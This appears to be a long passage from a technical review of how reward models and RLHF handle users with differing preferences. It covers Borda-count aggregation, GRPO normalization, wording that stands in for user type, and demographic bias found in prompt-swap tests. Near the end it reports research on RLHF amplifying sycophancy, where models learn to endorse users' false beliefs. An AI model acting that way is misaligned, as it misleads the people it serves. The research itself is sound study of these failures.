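A regression with user baselines and one effect per response estimates that hints lower the pass rate by 9.1 points compared with worked solutions, although the true difference is zero for every student. The regression estimates a single effect for questions, an increase of 3.8 points. Experts do far better than that after questions, and much of the excess goes into their estimated baselines. Their pass rates after hints then fall below these inflated baselines, and because experts get most of the hints, the estimated effect of hints is negative.

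In general, the estimate for each response is a proper weighted average of its own effects plus a weighted sum of the other responses' effects, with weights that sum to zero. The second part vanishes if each of the other responses affects everyone equally. It may also be small in practice. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues reanalysed Project STAR, an American experiment that randomly assigned pupils within schools to a small class, a class with a teaching aide, or an ordinary class. The effects varied a lot between schools, so the bias could have been large, but it was minimal because the variation was mostly unrelated to the weights on the other treatments' effects.

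An assistant that adapts to its users won't avoid this problem, because it gives each response more often to the users that response helps. The simplest precaution is to compare two responses at a time, using only the occasions when a user got one of them. In this example, that would correctly estimate the effect of hints as zero. Adding time effects can make the problem worse. *Two-way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences Estimators with Several Treatments* (de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille, 2020) finds that the estimate for each treatment can then combine negative weights on that treatment's own effects with contamination from the effects of other treatments.

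### Averaging wins and losses

Everything so far assumes that the outcome is a number, such as a quiz score or a pass rate. Preference labels record only which response won, and a reward model trained on them learns a different average.

Take two responses, A and B, and suppose that 60% of users prefer A by 2 log-odds while 40% prefer B by 4. A user in the larger group picks A 88% of the time, and one in the smaller group picks A 2% of the time. Overall, A wins 0.6 × 0.881 + 0.4 × 0.018 = 53.6% of comparisons. A Bradley–Terry model with one score per response fits these labels best when its predicted chance that A wins equals the observed share, so

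fitted gap = log(0.536 / 0.464) = 0.14 in favour of A

The mean reward points the other way: 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4, or 0.4 in favour of B.

The two disagree because a user can't do more than choose B every time. Doubling the smaller group's preference from 4 to 8 log-odds raises its chance of picking B only from 98.2% to nearly 100%. A still wins 52.9% of comparisons, and an even stronger preference in the smaller group could not reverse that.

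Neither answer serves both groups. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Correctness to Preference*, give a formula for what is lost by choosing one response for everyone. If z is a user's chance of preferring A, choosing separately for each user raises the share of comparisons won by

average of |z − ½| − |average of z − ½|

In this example, giving everyone A wins 54% of comparisons, and giving each user the response they usually prefer wins 92%.

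Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a Bradley–Terry model ranks three or more responses by Borda count, a voting rule that, in their version, scores each candidate by its average chance of beating the others. As with two responses, fitting the model makes each response's predicted number of wins match its actual number. A response's predicted wins rise with its score, so if all responses face the same mix of opponents, the one with the most wins gets the highest score. The theorem assumes unlimited data and a model flexible enough to give every response its own score, so neither more labels nor a larger model would change the result.

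Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda count ranks responses in the same order as the mean reward if the variation caused by hidden context is independent and identically distributed across responses, as ordinary carelessness might be. User types break this condition, because the same trait that makes a hint better for an expert makes a worked solution worse. The two rankings can still agree, but they are no longer guaranteed to.

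Their example of a failure is a chatbot that advises students on college applications. Most of its users come from high-income families and slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students. The information matters enormously to the minority who need it, so including it raises the mean reward, but the reward model learns to score responses higher when they leave it out.

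Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested pooling on real labels. In a public dataset from Anthropic, raters chose the more helpful response for half the labels and the more harmless response for the other half. An ordinary reward model's input doesn't include which question the rater was answering. They tested reward models on pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. A model trained only on the harmlessness labels preferred the harmful response for 3.7% of the prompts, compared with 52.4% for one trained only on the helpfulness labels and 25.1% for one trained on both. The hidden context was the instruction to the rater, but the same problem would arise if two types of user disagreed.

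*MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) studied real groups of people using direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the assistant on comparisons without a separate reward model. On two datasets that recorded annotators' education, the trained model tended to favour the preferred response less strongly for education groups that supplied few labels. This fits the theory, though small groups could fare worse for other reasons.

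Their proposed method lets the strength of preferences vary at random across comparisons instead of fixing it. This improved results for many subgroups on one of the datasets. But the strength is always positive, so the method can represent people who hold the same preference more or less strongly, but not people with opposite preferences. With only the two responses in the example above, it would still favour A.

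### Dependence on which responses were compared

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, extend the Borda result to DPO and work out several examples in which it gives odd results. One concerns the length of summaries, with three equally common types of user:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
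| Reward for type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward for type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mean reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The reward model scores the medium summary highest, even though it has the lowest mean reward. Types A and C usually prefer it to the short summary, and types B and C usually prefer it to the long one, so it beats each of the other two in 50.3% of comparisons. The margin is tiny, but an assistant trained hard enough on these scores would write medium summaries for everyone. Giving each type its favourite summary would yield a mean reward of 3.

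Borda count also depends on which responses people compared. In another of their examples, two equally common types give one response rewards of 6 and 3 and a second response rewards of 1 and 9. The second has the higher mean, 5 against 4.5, and narrowly wins when these are the only options. Adding a third response with a reward of 2 for both types reverses this ranking, although the third response is neither type's favourite. The first response beats the third 86% of the time, while the second beats it only 63% of the time, so the first now has the higher Borda count, 0.62 against 0.55. The model therefore ranks the top two in the wrong order, even though the response with the higher mean reward still wins more than half the time in every pair.

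The third response can reverse the ranking of the other two even when it is rare. In a variant where both types of user give it a reward of 4, raising its share of the sampled responses from 2% to 4% is enough to do so. The reversal happens even with unlimited labels.

Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards for different groups from 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions to see how often this might matter. Changing how often each answer appeared in comparisons could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions (20%) and the top answer for 136. On a question about buying an electric vehicle, Borda count ranked first an answer that each political group ranked only second or third. These are survey answers with preferences inferred from a model, so the 20% is at best a rough guide to chatbot responses.

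Training a language model makes this problem harder to avoid, because the model usually writes the responses that people compare. As training changes what the model writes, it also changes the mix of responses that any given response is compared against. A reward model fitted to the new comparisons could then reverse its ranking of two old responses, even though no user's preferences had changed.

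### What anonymous labels cannot reveal

No other method can recover mean reward from the same labels, as the 60/40 example suggests. In that example, mean reward favours B by 0.4, but A wins 53.6% of comparisons. A would win the same share if everyone preferred it by 0.14 log-odds. If the labels don't record who gave them, no algorithm can distinguish these two populations from comparisons of A and B.

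Siththaranjan and colleagues proved a version of this for users who always choose the response they like better. Shirali and colleagues generalized it to any model in which the chance of choosing a response varies continuously with the difference in reward. One of their proofs starts with any population, adds indifferent users, and strengthens the original members' preferences to compensate. If one user in a thousand prefers response A by 1,000 units of reward and everyone else is indifferent, the mean reward favours A by 1 unit, but A wins only 50.05% of comparisons. As more indifferent users are added, the labels become indistinguishable from coin tosses whichever response has the higher mean reward, so no algorithm can always recover the right ranking from them.

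They also show that standard estimation methods can't use anonymous labels to recover how much users disagree, though two labels from the same user are enough for a partial correction. Siththaranjan and colleagues had proposed a reward model that estimates a spread of scores for each response, and it detected the mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness labels. The text explained 53% of the variation in scores for the mixture, compared with 89% for helpfulness alone and 77% for harmlessness alone. But the method's estimate of disagreement depends partly on assuming a shape for the spread, such as a bell curve. With only two responses, a large gap between their scores with a large spread fits the labels exactly as well as a small gap with a small spread. Even a correct estimate would show only that people disagree, not which people need which response.

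Knowing the types solves the problem in principle, but it can mean discarding nearly all the data. Suppose a company shows A and B to panels of five users, three of whom prefer A by 2 log-odds and two of whom prefer B by 4. Among unanimous panels, the odds in favour of A are e^(3 × 2 − 2 × 4), or e^−2, so they favour B by about 7 to 1, as mean reward does. But only about one panel in 540 would be unanimous. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any loss function that trains the assistant directly on such panels and reliably finds the best policy must discard every panel whose members disagree. Fitting a separate reward model to each type and averaging their scores avoids discarding this data.

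In one simulation, a reward model trained on pooled, anonymous labels still got most pairs right, at least for simple preferences. Shirali and colleagues relabeled a dataset of chatbot conversations with three simulated user types, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. The model trained on anonymous labels agreed with the true mean reward on 89.6% of test pairs, compared with 93.9% for a model trained on unanimous labels.

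Training on numerical outcomes can avoid part of the problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that least-squares regression on numerical rewards recovers the mean over hidden context. A company with quiz scores should therefore train on the scores rather than convert each pair into a win and a loss. It would still have to check the weights, because unequal assignment can also bias a regression on scores.

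### What GRPO's normalization does to the average

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) adds another layer of weighting during the assistant's training. Suppose each sampled response scores 1 for a pass or 0 for a failure, as it might with a simulated student, and a share q of the group passes. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, q, from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation, √(q(1 − q)). A pass then gets an advantage of √((1 − q)/q), and a failure gets −√(q/(1 − q)). The average absolute advantage across the group is 2√(q(1 − q)).

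Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, apply this formula to three groups of users with pass rates of 90%, 10% and 50%. The average signals are 0.60, 0.60 and 1.00. They conclude that GRPO suppresses users who nearly always or nearly never get what they want. But a pass-or-fail reward carries little signal for such users to begin with:

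| Pass rate | Average signal before dividing | Average signal after dividing |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| 10% | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Dividing by the standard deviation narrows the gap. It gives more weight to users at the extremes than training directly on pass rates does.

Normalization can change which response training reinforces. Suppose 60% of the tutoring company's students are experts, and the assistant starts by giving everyone hints half the time. Hints lower the overall pass rate by 2 points (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2), so worked solutions are the better single choice. After normalization, the novices' contrast goes from −20 points to −0.20/0.50 = −0.40, and the experts' goes from +10 points to 0.10/0.357 = 0.28. The weighted average is now 0.6 × 0.28 − 0.4 × 0.40, which is slightly above zero, so training pushes the assistant towards hints.

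Wang and colleagues propose P-GRPO, which replaces the mean and standard deviation of the current group of responses with running values for a cluster of similar users. This would not correct the imbalance in their example, although they present it as the cure. A cluster with a 90% pass rate has the same standard deviation in its history as in a typical group of responses, so the signals would still be 0.60, 0.60 and 1.00. The method does change how training treats easy and hard prompts within a cluster, and its running values are steadier than those computed from a few responses.

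P-GRPO seems to help. On a task of predicting which film a user would watch next, it raised accuracy from 71.9% to 75.7% and slightly narrowed the gap between the best- and worst-served clusters, from 12.5 to 11.3 points. Assigning users to clusters at random removed the benefit, so the method needs the information about users that a reward model lacks when it can't tell them apart.

Zhang and colleagues, who propose a method called PARPO, make a different criticism. They assume that GRPO calculates one mean and one standard deviation across different users with the same query. Standard GRPO samples a group for a single prompt, so this happens only if a developer mixes several users' rewards in one group. If a developer did this in the original tutoring example, with equal numbers of novices and experts, the pooled mean would be about 72%. An expert's worked solution, with an 80% pass rate,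 would get a positive advantage although a hint would have been better, and a novice's worked solution, at 60%, would get a negative one although it was the right choice. Pooling brings back the baseline difference that within-user comparison was supposed to remove. To prevent this, PARPO tracks a running mean and variance for each user, which again requires knowing who the user is.

### Is average reward the right target?

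Calling Borda count a mistake assumes that the model should have learned mean reward. Shirali and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing out that adding 10 to all of one user's rewards would leave every label unchanged. Such an arbitrary constant shouldn't change how responses rank once users' rewards are combined. Under mild conditions, only weighted sums meet this requirement, and equal weights are the obvious choice unless there is a reason to weight users differently. Rules that protect the worst-off user don't meet it, because the constants determine who counts as worst off.

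Mean reward also doesn't depend on which other responses people compared. When the reward is a pass rate, maximizing the mean maximizes the number of students who pass.

The argument is less convincing for preference labels, because it deals with the constants but assumes that users' rewards share a scale. If the 40% who prefer B by 4 log-odds are just more careful readers, and everyone has the same amount at stake, then A is the better single choice, and Borda count picks it while the mean reward picks B. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and that limiting how much any one person's intensity counts gives some protection, though people can also gain by misreporting their preferences under Borda count.

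Shirali and colleagues consider the choice of target a social and policy question. They accept that a policymaker might give more weight to disadvantaged people, and they warn against assuming that a trained model represents what its users collectively want.

Delayed outcomes such as quiz results show that novices pass less often than experts. This reopens the question of whether to protect the worst-off users, because the case against doing so rests on not knowing each user's baseline. If 80% of the students were experts, giving everyone hints would raise the average pass rate by 4 points but lower novices' pass rate from 60% to 40%. A company could reasonably decide that this is a bad trade, but it would need the baselines to do so, and within-user contrasts remove them.

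## How does a reward model come to depend on a user type it was never given?

Novices and experts usually phrase their questions differently. An expert might ask why a test has fewer degrees of freedom than data points, while a novice stuck on the same problem writes that the answer keeps coming out wrong. Such wording is a proxy for user type, meaning that it is visible in the text and statistically linked to type. A reward model that reads the conversation can use a proxy even if the company removed user types from the data before training or never recorded them.

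### Wording as a stand-in for type

Suppose a reward model learns from within-user contrasts pooled across students, and its input includes the student's message. If training minimizes squared error, the best prediction for a message x is the average contrast among the students who write such messages:

predicted contrast given x = Σ P(type k | x) × d(k)

Here d(k) is the average contrast for type k, and P(type k | x) is the share of that type among the training contrasts with that text. (This assumes that, within a type, wording is unrelated to how well a hint works.)

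In the tutoring example, let technical wording appear in 90% of experts' messages and 20% of novices'. Half the students are experts, so experts write 45 of every 55 technical messages, or 82%, and 5 of every 45 plain ones, or 11%. The learned effect of a hint is then

after technical wording: 0.818 × 10 − 0.182 × 20 = +4.5 points

after plain wording: 0.111 × 10 − 0.889 × 20 = −16.7 points

An assistant trained on these scores would give hints after technical messages and worked solutions after plain ones.

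| Rule | Novices who pass | Experts who pass | All students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked solutions for everyone | 60% | 80% | 70% |
| Follow the wording | 56% | 89% | 72.5% |
| Follow the true type | 60% | 90% | 75% |

Following the wording achieves half the gain of knowing each student's type. But the one novice in five who writes technically gets a hint, which reduces their chance of passing by 20 percentage points and lowers the novices' overall pass rate from 60% to 56%. The experts' gain may or may not justify this loss.

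The model can learn such a cue from little data. The two predictions are 21 points apart, and fewer than 300 pairs of quizzes, each from a different student, would give an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual 5% significance level. Learning what one student needs would take dozens of pairs from that student.

A hint is the better choice only when the student is more than two-thirds likely to be an expert, so a weak cue can shift the scores without changing the response. Several weak cues together can change it. If three independent cues are each 1.5 times as common among experts, a message with all three comes from an expert 77% of the time, and the predicted effect of a hint is +3.1 points. Developers looking for one suspicious word would probably miss this combined effect.

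The probabilities in the formula describe the training data, which may not match the users the assistant later serves. If novices had supplied four-fifths of the contrasts, the predicted effect of hints after technical wording would be −4.1 points, and everyone would get worked solutions. Suppose instead that the company trains its reward model on an even mix of students and then sells the tutor to a school where 90% are novices. Only a third of the technical messages there come from experts, so hints lower the pass rate after such messages by 10 points, but the reward model still scores hints 4.5 points higher than worked solutions.

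A difference in baseline pass rates alone would not make the reward model depend on user type. Suppose experts passed 80% of the time after a worked solution and 75% after a hint, and novices passed 60% and 55% of the time. The pass rate is 5 points lower after a hint for both types, so the formula gives −5 whatever the message looks like.

A reward model trained on single outcomes would still benefit from inferring type in that case. It would predict a 76% pass rate for a worked solution after a technical message and 62% after a plain one, because experts pass more often with either response. Its predictions for hints would differ by the same 14 points, so the difference cancels when GRPO compares responses to the same message. As before, whether it cancels exactly depends on the units. A drop of 5 points is 0.29 log-odds for these experts and 0.20 for these novices, so a model that works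 in log-odds would gain slightly from inferring type, though this would never change which response it ranks higher.

### Dependence without a real interaction

Technical wording can also predict the contrasts because of differences between tasks, which can be mistaken for differences between users. Suppose hints raise everyone's pass rate by 10 points on geometry problems and lower it by 20 points on algebra problems. If 80% of experts' questions are about geometry but only 20% of novices' are, the experts' contrasts will average +4 points and the novices' −14. The two responses in each contrast are compared on matched problems, but different users' problems need not match.

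A reward model that could always identify the topic would not need the user's type here. But many messages are as vague as "I'm stuck on question 4", and the model can only infer their topic from the rest of the text. With the same wording frequencies as before, it would score hints 0.7 points higher after a vague technical message and 12 points lower after a vague plain one. An expert stuck on algebra would get a hint because experts usually ask about geometry.

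User type and topic are correlated in practice. In a survey reported in *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), the odds of using chatbots for practical tasks were 1.86 times as high among regular users with a degree as among those without one. Younger people were more likely to use chatbots for deep conversations.

Chance can produce the same kind of dependence. In the earlier class whose students didn't differ, single contrasts had a standard deviation of 66 points. If a word appears in half of 2,000 such contrasts, chance alone will make the average contrast with the word differ from the average without it by more than 6 points about 5% of the time. If the word appears in only 50, that margin grows to 19 points. A reward model can draw on thousands of words and phrasings, and the rare ones, which could include the dialect of a small minority, give the noisiest estimates.

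Testing the reward model on new students would expose most of these cues that worked by chance, because they would stop being predictive. A cue that stands in for topic would still pass the test as long as experts kept asking about geometry.

A harder problem is lack of overlap, which arises when users of one type rarely or never see some kinds of response. Suppose the tutor has always written detailed hints for experts and brief ones for novices, and detailed hints help everyone while brief hints hurt everyone. The contrasts will show hints helping experts and hurting novices. The length of the hints causes this difference, but no novice received a detailed hint, so user type explains the data equally well, and more data of the same kind would not help.

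Kobalczyk and van der Schaar state the requirement formally. Each combination of relevant prompt and response features must have some chance of occurring for every type of user. They argue that ordinary data collection is likely to violate this requirement, because the people who judge the responses also write the prompts.

### When user type and prompt type coincide

Their main experiment measures how much harm a lack of overlap does. It reuses Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness labels, in which the raters for the two objectives also saw different prompts, since many prompts in the harmlessness half try to elicit bad behaviour. Siththaranjan and colleagues had already added synthetic labels so that every pair of responses has a winner under both objectives.

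This allowed Kobalczyk and van der Schaar to control how closely the rater's objective followed the type of prompt, using a parameter ρ, the probability that the two match. At ρ = 0.5, a rater with either objective is equally likely to see either type of prompt. At ρ = 1, raters see only prompts from the half that matches their objective, helpful or harmless. They built six training sets with values of ρ from 0.5 to 1, each with 30,000 comparisons split equally between the two objectives.

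They trained three reward models on each set. All three use fixed numerical summaries of the text from the language model Llama-3-8B, and all three receive the rater's objective as an input:

- The base model simply adds the objective to the text summary and predicts a score.
- The multihead model first turns the text into a shared representation, then passes it to one of two separate scoring networks, depending on the objective.
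- The adversarial model is a multihead model with an extra network that tries to guess the objective from the shared representation. Training rewards the representation for defeating that guess, which should remove information about the type of prompt.

The test measured how accurately the models predicted preferences on mismatched cases, such as a helpfulness rater judging a prompt from the harmless half. Random guessing would score 50%.

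| ρ | Base, mismatched | Multihead, mismatched | Adversarial, mismatched | Range on matched cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% | 60.9–66.3% |
| 0.7 | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% | 62.5–67.6% |
| 0.9 | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% | 64.2–68.4% |
| 1.0 | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% | 64.1–68.4% |

When objective and prompt type coincided completely, all three models' accuracy on mismatched cases fell to just below 55%. With fully mixed data they had reached only 60% to 64%, so the lack of overlap removed half of the base model's advantage over chance and about three-quarters of the adversarial model's. Accuracy on matched cases held steady or rose slightly as ρ increased, so a company that tested its reward model only on data like its training data would not notice the decline.

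The adversarial architecture helped only when the data had some overlap. At ρ = 1, the adversarial model did slightly worse than the base model. At ρ = 0.9, when one comparison in ten was mismatched, it did 3 points better. Those 3,000 mismatched comparisons raised its accuracy by more than 5 points over ρ = 1, but raised the base model's by only 1 point. For a tutoring company, this suggests that occasionally giving each type of student the unusual response could make the reward model much more accurate, provided the model is designed to use the resulting comparisons.

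The experiment uses preference labels, which are synthetic for the mismatched cases, so it can't show how large the effect would be for delayed outcomes. It also makes the task easier by giving the models each rater's objective. A tutoring company's reward model would have to infer the student's type from the same text that reveals the topic, which makes type and topic harder to separate.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar found the same weakness in a second experiment that had no user types. They rewarded responses for following instructions and for truthfulness, weighting the first three times as heavily, and varied how strongly the two qualities were correlated in training. On pairs where one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better, accuracy fell from 64.5% with no correlation to 59.7% at a correlation of 0.6 and 57.8% at 0.9. The correlation in the original UltraFeedback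 dataset, which they drew on, is 0.63.

### What language models pick up from wording

Developers usually build a reward model from a pretrained language model, so it starts with whatever that model can already infer from a message. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) tested three reward models and found that they scored identical responses differently when the prompt included a user profile. Adjusting to a user who has given no profile is harder for a model, and most of the evidence on this comes from assistant models rather than reward models.

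In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) used 8,011 real conversations between chatbots and people who had reported traits such as age, gender and ethnicity. They placed each conversation before a new question whose answer should not depend on the user, such as whether to see a doctor about a symptom or what starting salary to ask for. They then checked whether the answers of two open models, Llama 3 and Qwen3, differed between groups.

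Both models were sensitive to ethnicity and gender in all five areas tested. In some areas, answers for Black and White users, or for women and men, differed significantly on more than half of the questions. With thousands of conversations, even tiny differences are detectable, so these counts don't measure how large the differences were. The largest average gap in recommended salary was just over $400. Kearney and colleagues didn't examine which features of the conversations caused the differences, and they note that some users may have stated their identity outright.

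*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) largely repeated this test with three newer or smaller models and added 26,521 conversations from a second dataset. It also found significant differences between groups, but the largest were two questions in 50 and $883 in salary. By contrast, recommended salaries for individual conversations differed by up to $20,000. Older users got lower salary recommendations in the first study, but younger users got slightly lower ones in the second.

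The main driver was the topic of the earlier conversation. The average difference between the salaries that Google's Gemma 3 model recommended to two users shows this clearly:

| | Same topic | Different topics |
|---|---|---|
| Same demographic group | $1,483 | $1,677 |
| Different groups | $1,508 | $1,681 |

Changing the topic added about $170 to $190, and changing the group added $4 to $25. Topic is also partly a proxy for group, because younger people talk about job searches more often. Conversations about job searches led to lower salary recommendations. When Neplenbroek and colleagues added topic to their statistical models, the influence of demographic traits typically fell by about 15%. This is the geometry and algebra problem in real conversations. It suggests that much of what looks like a response to identity may be a response to subject matter.

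They also tested directly whether a model can identify users, by asking Kimi K2.6, a much larger model, to guess each person's traits from one conversation. It did better than always guessing the most common group on only two of seven traits, gender and English proficiency. On education, the trait closest to the novice and expert types in the tutoring example, it scored 33 on a scale similar to percentage accuracy, while always guessing the most common group scored 60.

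Other researchers have looked inside the models with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a trait from a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Chen and colleagues (2024) reported that probes could read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Llama-2-Chat with 94% to 98% accuracy. However, the conversations were synthetic: GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat itself had written them while playing users with those traits. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained a classifier on nothing but counts of words and short letter sequences from the same conversations, and it did about as well:

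| Trait | Probe on the model's activations | Wording alone |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 98% |
| Gender | 94% | 92% |
| Education | 96% | 97% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 96% |

So the model may build an internal representation of its user, but the probes' accuracy doesn't establish that it does. This hardly matters for a reward model, because word counts already predict user type well enough for the proxy mechanism to work. Garg also found that some of the cues were specific to the model that wrote the conversations. The classifier's accuracy fell to between 76% and 90% when it was trained on one model's conversations and tested on another's.

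*It's How You Ask* (2026) reports a similar result for phrasing. Probes on a small Llama model distinguished phrasing associated with women from phrasing associated with men with up to 98.8% accuracy. This accuracy shows how readily the model distinguishes the two styles, but not how many women write that way.

Results from artificial cues may not carry over to real conversations. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked three open models multiple-choice questions about the users in real chats and adversarial prompts, covering traits such as education and complexity of reasoning. They then trained probes to predict the models' answers from the models' activations. Probes trained on messages with an added cue about the user scored 0.98 or 0.99 (out of 1) on similar messages but only about 0.4 on natural messages. Probes trained on natural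 messages scored about 0.7.

These probes predict the model's inferences about a user, which may be wrong. Holmov and colleagues edited the internal representation of these inferences and showed that it is stable. In Llama-3.1-8B, editing a compressed version of this representation changed 78% of the model's answers about the targeted trait, and in one example a similar edit changed which film it recommended.

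An internal signal of this kind also tracks a model's behaviour when users don't state their demographic group. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) wrote pairs of conversations that differed only in hints such as a food, a hobby or a piece of slang, then asked five open models to recommend films. The recommendations shifted significantly in 31 of 45 combinations of model and demographic group. Larger changes in a model's activations went with larger shifts in its recommendations, with correlations of up to 0.87, but many of the weaker cases showed little or no relationship.

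Removing the activation direction associated with a cue could suppress the cue's effect, which is better evidence of causation than a probe can give. When a conversation contained cues to two traits, such as race and age, the combined shift was 28% to 38% smaller than the sum of the two separate shifts. The cues were deliberately stereotypical, so these figures probably overstate the effect of ordinary messages. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traces one such inference through individual neurons, from a user's remark about lifting heavy weights to the model's output that the user is male.

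None of these studies shows training creating a dependence on a trait that nobody supplied, but one incident at Anthropic comes close. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) examined these cases with a tool that translates a model's activations into text. In one conversation, the translations repeatedly mentioned Russian well before the model switched to it and before the user mentioned vodka. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" made no difference.

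The tool often invents details, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for a cause in the training data. They found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in its original language. The correct response therefore depended on the user's native language, which was not labeled, so learning to detect even faint traces of it in the prompt helped the model do better in training. This model was trained to imitate example responses rather than maximize a reward, but the incentive to infer the hidden trait was the same.

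## Do reward models already score responses by who is asking, and does training amplify it?

A prompt swap test changes only the user information in a prompt, such as "I'm a novice" to "I'm an expert", and checks whether a reward model's scores change. A reward model might score every response higher for experts, which is a constant shift. Or it might change how far one response is ahead of another, which is a changed ranking. Suppose two reward models score a tutor's responses as follows:

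| | Novice's prompt | Expert's prompt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, hint | 0.2 | 0.5 | +0.3 |
| Model A, worked solution | 0.4 | 0.7 | +0.3 |
| Model B, hint | 0.2 | 0.5 | +0.3 |
| Model B, worked solution | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

Model A scores worked solutions 0.2 higher than hints for everyone, and scores both 0.3 higher for experts. GRPO subtracts the average score for each prompt, so the extra 0.3 cancels, just as a user's baseline cancels when we compare outcomes within the same user. Model B scores worked solutions 0.2 higher than hints for novices, but hints 0.1 higher for experts, so GRPO would train the assistant to answer the two groups differently.

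Anyone who tested only the hint would see a change of +0.3 in both models and couldn't tell them apart. Testing only the worked solution would make Model B look as if it ignored the user. A useful test therefore needs at least two responses, r and r′, each scored under both prompts, x and x′:

change in ranking = [s(x, r) − s(x, r′)] − [s(x′, r) − s(x′, r′)]

Any constant shift cancels out in this formula. A nonzero result means that the score difference between r and r′ depends on the user, though their order may stay the same.

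Constant shifts are harmless only when training compares responses to the same prompt. If a developer instead trained on every conversation that scored above a fixed threshold, either model would fill the training data with experts' conversations.

### The same response under two prompts

Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, built 2,582 pairs of prompts that differ only in the race or gender they mention. Of these, 1,636 contrast Black with white and 946 contrast female with male. They drew on four public sources, including health questions and everyday chatbot requests. One language model wrote the two versions of each prompt, and another checked and labeled them under a policy developed with domain experts.

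| Label | Pairs | What a good assistant should do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | 1,737 | Give both users the same advice in the same tone | Cooking instructions |
| Dependent | 379 | Change the answer, because the correct one differs | Notable female or male filmmakers |
| Agnostic | 466 | Either | Advice before a blind date |

Demir and colleagues acknowledge that these labels involve contestable value judgments. They tested the reward model on the invariant pairs, where a difference is hardest to defend. They sampled 16 responses to each prompt from a small assistant and used Skywork, an open reward model, to score each response under both versions of the prompt. They kept only responses that contained no demographic words to swap, so each response was identical in both scorings.

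| | Race: white minus Black | Gender: male minus female |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference in score | +0.243 | +0.236 |
| Comparisons in which the white or male prompt scored higher | 69.0% | 73.8% |
| Difference for responses written to the white or male prompt | +0.331 | +0.379 |
| Difference for responses written to the Black or female prompt | +0.153 | +0.088 |

The last two rows can be used to separate the constant shift, c, from an own-prompt bonus, b, which a response gets only under the prompt it was written for. When the white prompt replaces the Black one, a response written to the white prompt gains both c and b, so c + b = 0.331. A response written to the Black prompt gains c but loses b, so c − b = 0.153. Solving the two equations gives c = 0.24 and b = 0.09. For gender, c is 0.23 and b is 0.15.

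The constant shift is larger and looks worse, but it has no effect on GRPO. The bonus is small. If two responses were equally good and each was written for a different prompt, a bonus of 0.09 would give the response that matches the prompt a 52% chance of winning under the Bradley–Terry model, and a bonus of 0.15 would give it 54%.

These averages may understate how much the reward model's rankings depend on the user. Removing every response with demographic words also removes the most obvious tailoring. The mean absolute difference was 0.51 for race and 0.44 for gender, about twice the mean difference, so the effect of swapping prompts varied a lot. Variation between prompts would cancel in GRPO. But if the effect varied between responses to the same prompt, it would change their ranking, even if the variation was unrelated to which version of the prompt they were written for.

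### How training can enlarge a small bonus

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on a fixed reward makes a behaviour more common. The standard objective maximizes reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Its ideal solution multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(β × score) and then rescales, where β is larger when the penalty is weaker. If a share p of the starting model's responses have some trait, then for small β

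change in share ≈ β × p(1 − p) × (average score with the trait − average score without it)

They study sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's false belief. Rewarding it also means ranking responses by who is asking, because a response that agrees with one user contradicts another. In their experiments, reward models often scored agreement higher than correction, and behaviour drifted in every configuration they considered. Because of the factor p(1 − p), a starting model that almost never endorses false beliefs will barely drift.

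The same formula shows what could happen to the own-prompt bonus. Suppose responses come in two equally good styles, one suited to each version of the prompt, and the starting model writes each style half the time for everyone. With a bonus of 0.09, the ideal solution is:

| β | White-prompt style, given to white users | White-prompt style, given to Black users |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 52% | 48% |
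| 10 | 71% | 29% |
| 50 | 99% | 1% |

So a small bias in the reward model can become an almost complete separation in the assistant. Demir and colleagues set their penalty so low that it corresponds to a β of about 1,000. At that level, the length of training probably limits the drift more than the penalty does.

### What happened in training

Demir and colleagues needed a starting model with few group differences to see the drift develop, so they fine-tuned a small open language model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 10,000 prompts from conversations that never referred to a person. They then ran 1,000 steps of GRPO using only invariant pairs, for which the two groups should get equivalent responses. They tested each model on pairs not seen in training.

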